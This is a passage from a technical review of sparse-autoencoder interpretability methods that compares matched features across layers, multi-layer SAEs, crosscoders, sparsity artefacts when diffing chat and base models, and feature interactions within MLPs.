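The average effect rose with similarity for all four measures, and the relationship was weakest for Jaccard similarity. Balcells and colleagues describe the measures as at least weak indicators of the causal effect. A high correlation makes it more likely that removing the earlier feature will change the later one, but it isn't enough to tell whether this will happen for a particular pair. Some of the scatter may come from the units, because the largest activation varies widely between features and the same proportional effect is a large number for one feature and a small one for another.

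Redundant features can hide each other's effects. Balcells and colleagues found a layer 1 feature for the word "Life" with two apparent sources at layer 0, one for organisations with "Life" in their names and one for terms such as "MetLife Stadium" and "Half-Life". The layer 1 feature was active at least 99.9% of the time when either source was, much like a logical OR. If both sources are active, removing only one may leave the layer 1 feature active, so a researcher who tests them one at a time could wrongly conclude that neither matters.

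Other researchers have had the same problem when measuring effects on the output. In a preliminary check for *Many Are My Names* (2026), removing a single feature rarely changed a behaviour already known to be tied to it. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) tests GPT-2 on a task where it must choose the correct one of two names. Removing a layer 9 feature for one name lowered the network's preference for the right answer by an average of 0.67 logits (units of the score it gives each token) on prompts where that name was correct. Removing 15 such features at once lowered the average preference over all prompts only from 3.71 to 3.33, and the network still answered 98.4% of them correctly. A good match may therefore fail a removal test because it has a duplicate elsewhere.

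### Switching off matched predecessors

Laptev and colleagues tested their claims about where residual-stream features in Gemma 2 2B come from by removing features. They chose five random tokens in each of 35 web texts and sampled up to 25 active features per token at each of layers 6, 12 and 18, which gave 13,106 features. For each one, they removed a matched predecessor from the previous residual stream, the MLP output or the attention output, then checked whether the feature was still active at the end of the layer. They defined the success rate as the share of features with an active predecessor that switched off.

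They compared four ways of choosing what to remove: the feature with the most similar decoder direction, all five of the most similar, one of those five at random, and the partner from one-to-one matching. Choosing at random succeeded much less often than choosing the most similar feature, so the ranking by cosine is informative even among close candidates. The results also depended on where the predecessors were:

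| Active predecessors | Result of removal |
|---|---|
| MLP or attention only | removing the closest feature worked about as well as removing the closest five |
| Previous residual stream and one other site | the closest one and the closest five gave different results, so the closest one may miss some causes |
| One site only, compared with several | removing a single predecessor reduced the later feature more when it was the only one |

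Laptev and colleagues found that residual-stream predecessors had the most influence overall. When a feature also had an MLP or attention predecessor, removing the residual one was about as likely to switch off that second predecessor as the feature itself. In most cases, the feature switched off only when they removed all its known predecessors. Even then, many features were about as likely to stay active as to switch off, so the matching had missed some of their causes.

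For MLP predecessors, though, the test says less about the network than it seems to. Nothing else runs between the MLP output and the end of the layer. If a predecessor has activation $z_p$ and decoder direction $d_p$, removing it lowers the input to the later feature by exactly

$$z_p\,(e \cdot d_p),$$

where $e$ is the later feature's encoder direction. Suppose that the later feature has an input of 9 and a threshold of 2, and the predecessor's activation is 10. If $e \cdot d_p$ is 0.8, the input falls to 1 and the feature switches off. If a less similar candidate has the same activation but a dot product of 0.3, the input falls only to 6 and the feature stays on. We should therefore expect the most similar candidate to beat a random one, whatever the network does with the direction afterwards. The test does show that the later dictionary's encoder reads what the earlier decoder writes,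 which similar decoder directions alone don't guarantee.

Removing a residual-stream or attention predecessor is more informative, because the blocks that follow can change their outputs in response. After Laptev and colleagues removed an MLP predecessor, however, a feature sometimes gained an attention predecessor at the same layer, which is hard to explain because attention runs before the MLP. This was uncommon, and they attributed it to sporadic behaviour, but it suggests some noise in the measurements.

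### Steering at one layer or several

Steering means strengthening or weakening a feature while the network generates text. To suppress talk of advanced physics, Laptev and colleagues started with ten features, most of them at layers 18 to 24, and used matching to find related features at other layers. They prompted Gemma 2 2B with the opening of a sentence about the biggest problem in theoretical physics. GPT-4o mini rated the continuations for coherence and how closely they kept to the topic.

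Changing the matched features at every layer from 0 up to some layer $l$ suppressed the topic better than changing those at layer $l$ alone. Both did better than changing only the ten original features, and the results depended less on the strength of the intervention. When only one layer was changed, the best layer was earlier for larger rescaling coefficients. The comparison somewhat favours changing several layers, because it doesn't hold the total size of the change fixed.

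In the opposite task, Laptev and colleagues started from layer 12 features for themes such as anger, weddings and religion, and tried to make the network write about them. Steering several layers usually produced more of the theme but could make the text less coherent. Layer 12, where the search had started, was not always the best layer to steer. In a smaller experiment on research methods, steering at layer 5 worked best, although all the starting features were at layer 12 or later. The steering strengths in that experiment were not properly tuned, so another layer might have worked best with different strengths.

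*Beyond Interpretability* (2025) reports the opposite result for an image-classification network. Steering only the last layer gave 68.08% accuracy, steering the last two gave 65.72%, and steering the last three gave 59.36%, which was worse than no steering. The researchers suggest that changes at one layer disturb the next and that these disturbances accumulate. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because a text can drift towards a theme in many acceptable ways, while an image is classified correctly only if its final vector stays in the region that the classifier maps to the right class.

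In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) developed a procedure on layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B and held out layer 17 to test whether it generalised. They found features by matching activations to the tags on Stack Exchange posts, and chose a steering strength for each feature from values between 100 and 575. Because they selected features separately at each layer, the procedure can be used to compare the layers as sources of useful features, but it doesn't trace one concept from layer 17 to layer 32.

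None of these experiments identified a single best depth for a concept. Laptev and colleagues came closest to comparing the same concept across several dictionaries, and the best layer in their experiments varied with the theme and the strength of the intervention.

### A failed match or an effect of depth

When steering through a feature works at one layer but steering through its match at another doesn't, the match may be wrong, or the same change may have different effects at different depths. If a researcher removes a feature at layer 12, later layers can't use it, but they can compensate for its absence. Removing its match at layer 20 doesn't undo the influence the feature has already had on the layers in between.

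One way to separate these explanations is to try each feature's direction at both layers. Suppose a researcher adds each vector at the same strength relative to the residual stream and measures the rise, in percentage points, in the share of texts about a topic. The numbers here are invented:

| Explanation | Layer 12 vector, added at 12 | Layer 12 vector, added at 20 | Layer 20 vector, added at 12 | Layer 20 vector, added at 20 |
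|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct match, depth changes the effect | 60 | 25 | 58 | 24 |
| Correct match, the network changes the direction | 60 | 20 | 15 | 55 |
| Failed match | 60 | 25 | 3 | 4 |

A researcher who tested each vector only at its own layer would see a fall from 60 to 24 in the first case and from 60 to 4 in the last, and might call both matches failures. In the first case, the two vectors are interchangeable at either layer, so the difference must come from depth. In the last, both features promote the topic at their own layers, but the network represents the topic with a different direction at each layer.

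The last pattern has another possible cause. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) distinguishes features whose activations fit a concept from features that push the network's output towards it. The first kind steered relatively poorly, even when they seemed relevant. Two features could therefore respond to the same text, and so be correctly matched by activation, although only one pushes the output towards the concept.

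Correctly matched features may also need interventions of different strengths. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that a feature needs a smaller push to make a network refuse a request if other features in its dictionary point in similar directions and also promote refusal. Matched features may have different numbers of such neighbours, so testing both at a single strength could make a correct match look like a failed one. Comparing them over a range of strengths avoids this mistake.

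A same-layer baseline would help here as well. In Li's experiments on one image network, with dictionaries of equal width, 41% of matched pairs passed at layer 11 but only 12% at layer 6. (Li had used the layer 11 setting to develop the test.) Most of the failures at layer 6 came from poor matches, since only 512 of the 2,560 pairs had both encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7. Even among those 512, only 59% passed, compared with about 80% of such pairs at layer 11. Anyone who steers through matches between two layers should expect some failures to come from the dictionaries, and the number may differ between the layers.

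Well-matched features at the same layer seldom had different effects at the output. Li looked for pairs whose contributions agreed at the layer but whose effects disagreed at the output, or the reverse, and retested the eight most consistent cases on new images. Only one showed the same pattern again, with an error of 0.178 at the layer and 0.451 at the output.

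## Dictionaries shared by many layers: multi-layer autoencoders and crosscoders

Training a single dictionary on several layers avoids the errors that come from matching features afterwards. Each feature has the same index at every layer, so a researcher can look up what it does at each one. But the designer has to decide beforehand what makes a feature at layer 5 the same as a feature at layer 10, and the two main designs define this differently.

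*Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik and colleagues, 2024) introduced the multi-layer SAE (MLSAE), which has one set of directions for all layers, so a feature is the same at two layers if it has the same direction at both. A month later, *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the crosscoder, which instead has one set of activations for all layers. A crosscoder feature is active on the same tokens at every layer, but its direction can change from layer to layer.

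The two definitions give different answers whenever the network changes either the direction or the tokens:

| Change between layers 5 and 10 | MLSAE | Crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| same direction, same tokens | one feature | one feature |
| new direction, same tokens | two features | one feature with two directions |
| same direction, different tokens | one feature, active on different tokens at each layer | two features |

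Multi-layer sparse autoencoders (MLSAEs) and crosscoders correspond to the two ways of matching features between separate dictionaries. An MLSAE matches features across layers by their direction, as decoder cosine similarity does, while a crosscoder matches them by when they activate, as activation correlation does.

### One set of directions for every layer

An MLSAE is an ordinary SAE trained on the residual stream from every layer. Lawson and colleagues treated the vector after each layer as a separate example, so a text of 1,000 tokens in a 12-layer network gives 12,000 examples. All of them pass through the same encoder and decoder. Each feature therefore has an activation at every layer on every token, and we can plot how that activation changes from layer to layer. Training an MLSAE takes about as much compute as training one SAE per layer on the same text.

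Minimising the plain squared error would favour the later layers, where the residual-stream vectors are longer. Lawson and colleagues avoided this by standardising the vectors and minimising the fraction of variance unexplained. They trained MLSAEs mainly on Pythia models, using TopK with usually 32 active features per vector. They report that the MLSAEs reconstructed the vectors about as well as single-layer SAEs.

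Over 10 million tokens, most features were active at many layers. On any one token, however, a feature was usually active at only one layer, and that layer differed between tokens. The researchers had expected features to switch on at some layer and stay on, because the residual stream carries information forward.

To measure this, Lawson and colleagues turned each feature's activations on a token into a distribution over layers. If $h_j(x_{t,l})$ is the activation of feature $j$ on token $t$ at layer $l$, then

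$$P(L = l \mid t, j) = \frac{h_j(x_{t,l})}{\sum_{l'} h_j(x_{t,l'})} .$$

The variance of this distribution is zero if the feature is active at a single layer and grows as the activity spreads out. They compared two ratios of variances:

$$R_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(L \mid J)]}{\text{Var}(L)}, \qquad R_{\text{token}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(L \mid J, T)]}{\mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(L \mid J)]},$$

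where $J$ is the feature and $T$ the token. The pooled ratio would be zero if every feature kept to a layer of its own, and 100% if all features had the same average layer. It came out between 54% and 88%, and broadly increased with the size of the network. The token ratio, which compares a feature's spread on a single token with its spread over all tokens, was only about 1% to 10%.

A made-up example shows what a token ratio in this range could mean. Suppose a feature is active on four tokens, always with the same strength and at two neighbouring layers: 2 and 3 on the first token, 4 and 5 on the second, 8 and 9 on the third, and 10 and 11 on the fourth. The variance across layers is 0.25 for each token and 10.25 when the tokens are pooled, so the token ratio is 2.4%. If the feature were active from layer 2 to layer 11 on every token, the ratio would be 100%.

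The result fits the high turnover that Balcells and colleagues found between the layers of GPT-2 small, but the MLSAE may exaggerate the turnover because TopK can switch off a feature whose direction is still present. With a learned threshold instead, features might stay active across more consecutive layers.

### Translating the layers into a common basis

The same information could also persist in a different direction, and an MLSAE would then need several features for it. Lawson and colleagues tested this with the tuned lens, an existing method that learns one affine map (a linear map plus a constant) per layer to translate the residual stream into the form it has at the final layer. They trained new MLSAEs with these maps applied before the encoder and inverted after the decoder. They expected more features to be active at several layers.

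The pooled ratio fell instead, to between 37% and 41%, while the token ratio rose. Part of the rise may be arithmetic, because the token ratio's denominator is the variance that the pooled ratio measures. But Lawson and colleagues also saw slightly more spreading across layers in their plots of a single prompt. They describe the results as qualitatively unchanged overall and conclude that drift in the representation is a significant obstacle to finding meaningful variables with SAEs.

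The tuned lens's failure to line the features up suggests, though not strongly, that different features drift in different ways. If each layer only re-encoded everything in new coordinates, one map per layer should have lined them up. But the tuned lens learns to reproduce the network's final prediction, and a map that is good for prediction may not align features that matter only in the middle of the network.

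### Choosing one layer per token

Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models*, kept the shared directions but fed the dictionary only one layer per token. Their design, RouteSAE, adds the residual-stream vectors from the candidate layers and multiplies the sum by a small learned matrix to get a score for each layer. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The shared SAE then receives the vector from the most probable layer, multiplied by that layer's probability.

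RouteSAE found 22.5% more interpretable features in Llama 3.2 1B than SAEs trained on a single layer, and an automated judge scored their interpretability 22.3% higher. This comparison used 64 active features, and RouteSAE drew on layers from a quarter to three quarters of the model's depth. But a version that chose layers at random sometimes found more features than the trained router, although its count fell faster as more features became active. Much of the gain in feature count may therefore come from including several layers rather than from choosing among them well.

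RouteSAE can't show how a feature develops through the network on one token, because it uses activations from only one layer for each token. It also uses that layer for all the token's features, even if one peaks in an early layer and another in a late one. The RouteSAE paper reports that a crosscoder found only about 200 interpretable features, compared with over 4,000 for RouteSAE. The researchers warn that the comparison may be unfair, since they applied the same activation threshold to both and had to build the crosscoder without official code.

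### One set of activations for every layer

A crosscoder has a separate encoder and decoder for each layer but only one activation per feature on each token. If $x_l$ is the vector at layer $l$, it computes

$$f = \text{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_l W_{\text{enc}}^{(l)} x_l + b_{\text{enc}}\Bigr), \qquad \hat{x}_l = W_{\text{dec}}^{(l)} f + b_{\text{dec}}^{(l)} .$$

The encoders' outputs from all the layers are summed to get the activations $f$, and each decoder uses the same $f$ to reconstruct its own layer. Feature $i$ therefore has one decoder vector per layer, $d_{i,1}, d_{i,2}, \dots$. The length of $d_{i,l}$ shows how much the feature contributes to the reconstruction of layer $l$, and researchers usually interpret it as a measure of how strongly the feature is present there.

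Lawson and colleagues had started with a design of this kind but dropped it because, with only one activation per token, they could not plot a feature's activity from layer to layer. They also doubted that one description should cover every layer, since an early layer mainly represents the token itself and a later one may represent much about the surrounding text.

Lindsey and colleagues studied crosscoders partly because of cross-layer superposition, the hypothesis that several layers jointly compute or represent one feature, as if they were a single wide layer. They also wanted to avoid counting the same feature again at each layer. In one of their hypothetical examples, two features are present at five successive layers, and the network combines them into a third that is present at the last three of those layers. Separate SAEs would have $2 \times 5 + 3 = 13$ features, linked by many arrows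 that only show a feature persisting, while an ideal crosscoder would have three features.

The loss that Lindsey and colleagues minimise is

$$\sum_l \lVert x_l - \hat{x}_l \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \sum_l \lVert d_{i,l} \rVert ,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The inner sum adds up the lengths of the feature's decoder directions. An apparently natural alternative is to join the directions into one long vector and use its length, $\sqrt{\sum_l \lVert d_{i,l} \rVert^2}$.

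Only one of the two penalties is lower when layers share a feature. Suppose a feature has activation 1 and a decoder direction of length 0.5 at each of four layers. Summing the lengths gives a penalty of 2, the same as for four separate SAE features with the same activations and lengths. Using the length of the joined vector gives a penalty of 1, so merging the four features would halve the penalty. Lindsey and colleagues chose the sum because it makes the loss comparable with the losses of separate SAEs and is better suited to finding features specific to one layer. They note that using the joined vector describes the whole network with fewer active features for the same reconstruction error.

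### An 18-layer comparison

Lindsey and colleagues compared a crosscoder, trained on the residual stream of all 18 layers of a network, to 18 SAEs, each trained on a single layer. They normalised each layer so that all contributed about equally to the loss, and varied the number of features and the length of training.

With the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a much lower loss than the separate SAEs. The layers must therefore share a good deal of structure, which separate SAEs represent repeatedly. With the same amount of computation, though, the separate SAEs did better, and at large compute budgets the crosscoder needed about twice as much computation to reach the same loss. Every crosscoder feature has weights at all 18 layers, so training a crosscoder with 100,000 features takes as much computation as training 18 SAEs with 100,000 features each.

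The crosscoder also described the whole network with far fewer active features than separate SAEs at the same reconstruction error. This is partly due to counting, since a surname feature that persists for ten layers counts as ten active features in separate SAEs and one in a crosscoder. The good reconstruction after merging is more informative, because merging would have made reconstruction worse if the features at different layers were active on different tokens.

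Lindsey and colleagues then examined how the lengths of features' decoder directions vary with depth. In a random sample of 50 features, most had a decoder direction that was longest at one layer and shorter before and after it. The decline was sometimes sudden but often gradual, and many features' decoder directions kept substantial length across most of the network. A gradual decline is consistent with cross-layer superposition, but it could also occur if one layer produces a feature and the next only amplifies it. They say that distinguishing between these explanations would ideally require circuit analysis.

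Lindsey and colleagues also trained a crosscoder on ten evenly spaced layers from each of three networks of different sizes. They grouped the features by the layers and networks in which their decoder vectors were long, and found four main patterns: the early layers of all three networks, the later layers of all three, the middle layers of the smallest network, and the middle layers of the two larger ones. This suggests that networks of different sizes differ most in their middle layers, but the researchers call the analysis very preliminary.

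### Directions that drift

A single feature's decoder directions were much more similar across layers than expected by chance, but they still changed substantially, even between layers where the feature remained strong. Some features kept a stable direction wherever they were strong, some changed direction gradually as they weakened, and a few persisted through the whole network while their direction changed rapidly. Lindsey and colleagues infer that the network doesn't just pass these features along unchanged.

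Drift helps explain why Cao and colleagues found far fewer good cosine matches between distant layers of GPT-2 than between neighbouring ones. It also supports Balcells and colleagues' suspicion that the direction for a given meaning changes within a few layers.

But a feature's decoder direction can change between layers even when the original direction stays the same. At each layer, training fits the direction that best rebuilds the vector from the shared activations, so the decoder also picks up anything else that is regularly present when the feature is active. Suppose a feature is the direction (1, 0) at layer 5, and by layer 10 the network adds (0, 1) whenever the feature is active. The best direction at layer 10 is then (1, 1), whose cosine with the original is 0.71. A crosscoder shows one feature that has turned by 45 degrees, although the original (1, 0) component is unchanged. An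 MLSAE could represent the same vectors with one feature that persists and another that appears later.

Projecting the layer 10 vectors onto the layer 5 direction would help to distinguish the two cases. The network has added something to the original direction if that direction is still there at full strength, and has moved or replaced it if it is gone. Lindsey and colleagues found that the decoder directions change, but the directions alone aren't enough to tell how often each case occurs.

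### Which layers a feature reads and writes

The crosscoder in the 18-layer experiment is acausal, so a feature's activation can depend on layers later than some of those it reconstructs. This makes it harder to tell where the network represents something. For example, an acausal crosscoder could have a feature for the word "bank" in sentences about rivers, which it detects from layer 15, after attention has brought in the context. The feature's decoder vector at layer 3 might still be long even if the network hasn't distinguished river banks from financial ones by then, because the network's activations at layer 3 contain general information about the word "bank" whenever the feature is active.

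Lindsey and colleagues also tried variants that restrict which layers a feature reads:

| Variant | A feature reads | A feature rebuilds |
|---|---|---|
| Acausal | all the chosen layers | the same layers |
| Weakly causal | one layer | that layer and all later ones |
| Strictly causal | the residual stream at one layer | the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones |

The strictly causal version in the table is a cross-layer transcoder. In the weakly causal version, the river-bank feature could not use layer 15 to rebuild layer 3. The weakly causal crosscoder needed three to four times as many features to match the acausal one, although it reached a given loss with slightly less computation.

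Lindsey and colleagues restricted each feature to a window of neighbouring layers and widened the window from one layer to the whole network. The loss improved steadily, and no narrow window gave most of the benefit. This fits their finding that many features extend across much of the network. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend acausal crosscoders for studying relationships between features after the fact. Causal crosscoders follow the order in which the network computes.

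### Between an MLP's input and output

Lindsey and colleagues also attached a crosscoder to two sites in the same layer, the MLP's input and its output. The encoder reads only the input, and the decoders reconstruct both. A transcoder also reads the input but reconstructs only the output, so it can't show which of its features were already present in the input.

Lindsey and colleagues compared the lengths of each feature's two decoder directions, one for the MLP's input and one for its output. The features fell into three clear groups: those with length only at the input, only at the output, or at both. They interpret the output-only group as features that the MLP has newly computed. Because the encoder uses only the MLP's input, they could trace a new feature back to its sources with the same calculation that links transcoder features.

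The new features often seemed more abstract than their source features. One was active on words for uniqueness, such as "special", "particular" and "exceptional". Its strongest inputs were features that each responded to one of these words in specific contexts. Lindsey and colleagues describe this pattern of greater abstraction as anecdotal.

The shared group, features with substantial length at both sites, may help explain drift. Their input and output directions were positively related on average, but the similarity was low and varied widely, so MLPs seem to pass on many features in a new direction. When an MLP adds a feature back to the residual stream in a different direction, the feature's overall direction changes.

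Laptev and colleagues traced residual-stream features to their sources by comparing decoder directions, so a feature that the MLP passes on in a new direction could look newly created. In a crosscoder, the feature would be shared because the same activation helps reconstruct both vectors.

### What sharing does to the comparison

A shared dictionary removes the need for a matching rule or a cosine threshold. It also removes a common source of disagreement between layers, the different random initializations of separate dictionaries. A different initialization can still produce a different shared dictionary, so the results need replicates as much as those of separate SAEs do.

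With a crosscoder, agreement between layers is no longer an independent finding, because each feature has a single activation for all the layers by construction. With two separate SAEs, a feature might appear at both layers or at only one, and either result is evidence about the network. In a crosscoder, the length of a feature's decoder vector can still differ between layers, but it depends partly on the loss.

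*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares two networks using a crosscoder in which some features are designated as shared. These features have the same decoder directions in both networks, and their sparsity penalty is between a tenth and a fifth of the penalty on the other features. The lower penalty encourages them to represent whatever the two networks have in common, so a measure of similarity based on how active they are would partly reflect the choice of penalty.

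Training a crosscoder requires choosing a set of layers. Lindsey and colleagues used all 18 layers of their network, while the crosscoders in Gemma Scope 2 cover four layers of each network. A four-layer crosscoder may show a feature at layers 9 and 29, but it can't show whether the feature was present at every layer in between. The set of layers also affects which features the loss favors. If each layer has equal weight, the loss favors late features more in a crosscoder on two early layers and eight late ones than in one on five of each.

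The counterpart of moving a tag is therefore changing the set of layers. A researcher could train one crosscoder on layers 5 to 10 and another on layers 5 to 15, each with several seeds, and match their features by their activations. If a feature appears in nearly every run of the first crosscoder but in no run of the second, its discovery depended on the set of layers. This comparison again requires matching features between dictionaries, but both dictionaries include layers 5 to 10.

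### Sparsity artefacts in comparisons of two models

The most thorough tests of what decoder lengths mean come from crosscoders that compare two networks at one layer. Lindsey and colleagues trained such a crosscoder on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features again fell into three clear groups, with decoder length only in the base model, only in the fine-tuned model, or in both.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, repeated the experiment on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. They measured the difference in length by

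$$\Delta = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d^{\text{chat}} \rVert - \lVert d^{\text{base}} \rVert}{\max(\lVert d^{\text{chat}} \rVert, \lVert d^{\text{base}} \rVert)}\right),$$

which is 1 for a feature with length only in the chat model, 0 for one with length only in the base model, and 0.5 for one with equal length in both. They called features above 0.9 "chat-only" and found 3,176 of them. Most turned out to be in the base model too, which Minder and colleagues attribute to two effects of the sparsity penalty.

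They call one of these effects complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature has activation 1 and really contributes a vector of length $c$ to one of the models. Minimising $(c - d)^2 + \lambda d$ gives a decoder length of

$$d = \max\Bigl(c - \frac{\lambda}{2},\ 0\Bigr).$$

With $\lambda = 0.4$, a contribution of length 1 in the chat model shrinks to 0.8, and a contribution of 0.15 in the base model shrinks to zero. The feature then looks chat-only, and its contribution to the base model becomes part of the reconstruction error.

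The other effect is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder represents one shared concept with different features in each model. A shared feature of length 1 in both models has a penalty of $1 + 1 = 2$. One chat-only feature and one base-only feature, each of length 1 and active on the same tokens, also have a total penalty of 2, so the penalty doesn't favor the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found pairs of chat-only and base-only features whose directions had a cosine similarity of 1.

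To detect both effects, they introduced a method called latent scaling. They took a chat-only feature's direction and found the multiple of it that best explained the base model's vectors $h^{\text{base}}$:

$$\beta^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_t \bigl\lVert \beta f(t)\, d^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(t) \bigr\rVert^2 .$$

They computed $\beta^{\text{chat}}$ in the same way and took the ratio $\beta^{\text{base}} / \beta^{\text{chat}}$. A ratio near zero means the feature really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near one means it is about equally present in both. Repeating the calculation on the crosscoder's errors detects shrinkage, and repeating it on the reconstructions detects decoupling.

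Replacing the penalty with BatchTopK largely solved the problem. BatchTopK keeps the strongest activations across a whole batch of tokens, which fixes the average number of active features but lets the number vary by token. Because it doesn't penalise length, it doesn't push weak contributions to zero. It also discourages splitting a shared concept into two features, since that uses two of the available places instead of one. With BatchTopK and the same L0 of 100, the chat-only features showed almost no sign of either effect.

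Minder and colleagues supported this with an intervention. They added selected features to the base model's vector, passed the result to the later layers of the chat model, and measured how close the output came to the chat model's own. They used 3,176 features from each crosscoder. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, adding the half with the largest differences in length closed 50% of the gap on the first nine tokens of a reply, while adding the other half closed 6%. In the crosscoder with the penalty, ranking features by difference in length didn't identify the important ones, but ranking them by latent scaling did.

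### Do the artefacts carry over to layers?

The 18-layer crosscoder and the MLP crosscoder both used a penalty on the sum of decoder lengths, so shrinkage and decoupling could both occur in them. Shrinkage would remove a feature from layers where its decoder is short. A feature with decoder length 1 at layer 8 and 0.15 at layer 3 would seem absent from layer 3, and a gradual decline might look sudden. Decoupling could split a persistent feature into an early one and a late one without changing the penalty. Both effects make features look more layer-specific than they are, so they can't easily explain why so many features extended across most of the network.

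The three groups between an MLP's input and output are more doubtful because they rest on the same comparison of lengths that proved misleading between models. Some apparently new features may have been weakly present at the input. An MLP probably does compute new features, so Minder and colleagues' results don't show that the groups are wrong, but their proportions and the clean gaps between them need to be checked without a penalty on length.

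Latent scaling would need a change to work for this. Minder and colleagues look for the chat direction in the base model, which is reasonable because shared features usually have nearly the same direction in both models. But directions drift between layers, so the test could miss a feature that is present in another direction. A better version would search over all directions for the vector $v$ that minimises $\sum_t \lVert f(t)\, v - x_l(t) \rVert^2$. This fit would also pick up anything that accompanies the feature, so it would need a comparison with features known to be absent.

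Replacing the penalty with BatchTopK still leaves unclear what the decoder lengths mean. In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) trained BatchTopK crosscoders on the residual stream at eight middle layers of four networks, with 16,384 features and 64 active on average. For each feature, they divided the sum of its decoder lengths by the largest one. The average ratio was above 7, on a scale from 1 for a feature with length at only one layer to 8 for a feature with equal lengths at all eight.

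Then they calculated the same ratio from the encoder's side. They set one layer's vector to zero in the crosscoder's input and measured the relative change in the feature's activation. If the changes for the eight layers are $s_1, \dots, s_8$, the ratio is

$$\frac{\sum_l s_l}{\max_l s_l} .$$

For example, changes of 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2 for four layers, and no change for the other four, give $1.6 / 0.8 = 2$. The measured average was also about 2. The features therefore helped rebuild nearly every layer, but their activations depended mainly on one or two.

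Demou and colleagues call this a structural failure and consider it distinct from the artefacts in two-model crosscoders. But a feature that the encoder reads from one layer may also exist in other layers. Neighbouring layers contain much of the same information, so an encoder may need only one of them. A weakly causal crosscoder would score 1 on this measure by design, because each feature reads a single layer. Lindsey and colleagues found that design promising for circuits. The low score counts mainly against the claim that a crosscoder feature combines evidence from many layers.

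Demou and colleagues changed the crosscoder in two ways to get features that depend on more layers. They factorised its weights, so that every feature's weights at the different layers are built from the same set of patterns. They also hid each layer from the encoder with a probability of 5% during training, while still requiring the crosscoder to rebuild all the layers. Factorising alone did not increase the number of layers a feature depended on, but factorising and hiding layers together roughly doubled it.

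They also tested how well single features could classify text in six tasks, such as identifying its topic or language. These are the average F1 scores, which combine precision and recall:

| Network | Separate SAE | Standard crosscoder | Factorised | Factorised and masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
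| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

The features of the factorised crosscoder without masking were the best classifiers in every network, even though they depended on few layers. Dependence on many layers therefore does not explain their performance, but it may matter for other purposes. In the masked crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, the features that depended on the most layers responded to concepts such as American states and cities or supernatural beings, while those that depended on only one layer responded to digits, punctuation and fragments of words. A language model judged 3,319 of the masked crosscoder's features to be about meaning, compared with 405 in the standard crosscoder.

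Hiding layers at random during training penalizes features that depend on only one layer, so the features' wider dependence is partly a result of the training objective. Demou and colleagues ran each main experiment only once and covered only eight middle layers, so we don't know how much the results depend on the random initialization or the choice of layers.

Decoder lengths can therefore mislead in two ways. A penalty on length can hide weak contributions, and a BatchTopK crosscoder can give a feature a nonzero decoder length at a layer just because the feature's activation predicts something there. *ChronoLens* (2026), a study of how networks represent different languages and periods, controls for false differences by training a second, "null" crosscoder with the same dictionary size and training procedure. It accepts a result only if the real crosscoder has at least twice as many condition-specific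 features as the null one.

As a control, a crosscoder could be trained on several copies of the same layer's activations, each with a little independent noise added. The copies differ only in noise, so any feature whose decoder vector has non-negligible length in only one copy must come from the noise or the training. Counting these features would show how many features to expect to appear layer-specific by chance.

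### Features that meet in the same neuron

Even a correct list of shared features doesn't explain how one layer's features produce the next layer's. If each feature had its own neurons, a researcher could follow each feature through an MLP separately. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) measured how far this is from being true, using an acausal BatchTopK crosscoder trained on 17 sites before and after the attention and MLP blocks of TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small network that writes children's stories.

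On a given token, feature $j$ contributes

$$f_j \,(w_k \cdot d_j)$$

to the input of neuron $k$, where $w_k$ is the neuron's input direction and $d_j$ is the feature's decoder direction at the site before the MLP. The feature with the largest contribution, ignoring its sign, is the dominant one for that neuron and token. The researchers treat the contributions of all the others as a measure of interaction, because the neuron's nonlinear response depends on the features together. They derived the measure from an attempt to prove bounds on the network's loss using the crosscoder, in which these contributions appear as an error term.

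On average, the dominant feature accounted for only 30% of the total size of the contributions. When the researchers kept only the dominant feature for each neuron and token in the middle layer, the MLP retained about 10% of the performance it had with the full reconstruction. Most of the computation that the crosscoder captured therefore depended on combinations of features.

Adding a penalty on the non-dominant contributions raised the dominant share from 30% to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction error. In a crosscoder with a moderate penalty, the dominant features alone retained 63% of the performance of the full reconstruction. In automated tests, a more strongly penalised version was about as interpretable as the original crosscoder. A stronger penalty raised the dominant share to 92% but increased reconstruction error by 25%.

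Two crosscoders attached to the same 17 sites, with almost the same reconstruction error, can therefore give quite different estimates of how many features a neuron combines. Some of the interaction in the original crosscoder must come from the particular directions it uses.

The interaction measure can also group features that work together. The researchers sorted the 1,536 features into 73 clusters and asked GPT-4o which of five descriptions belonged to a given cluster. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Cosine similarity mostly finds near-duplicates, whereas this measure also links features with different meanings that affect the same neurons.

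The measure covers only MLPs, so it leaves out interactions in attention and normalisation. The trade-off between interaction and reconstruction error was similar in the Pythia models, but the researchers did their main tests on TinyStories, whose neurons are easier to interpret than those of larger language models. The crosscoder also worked less well in deeper layers. With all features included, its reconstructions recovered more than 90% of the MLP's effect on the loss in the first layer but only 13% in the last.

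## Cross-layer transcoders tested on a network with a known circuit

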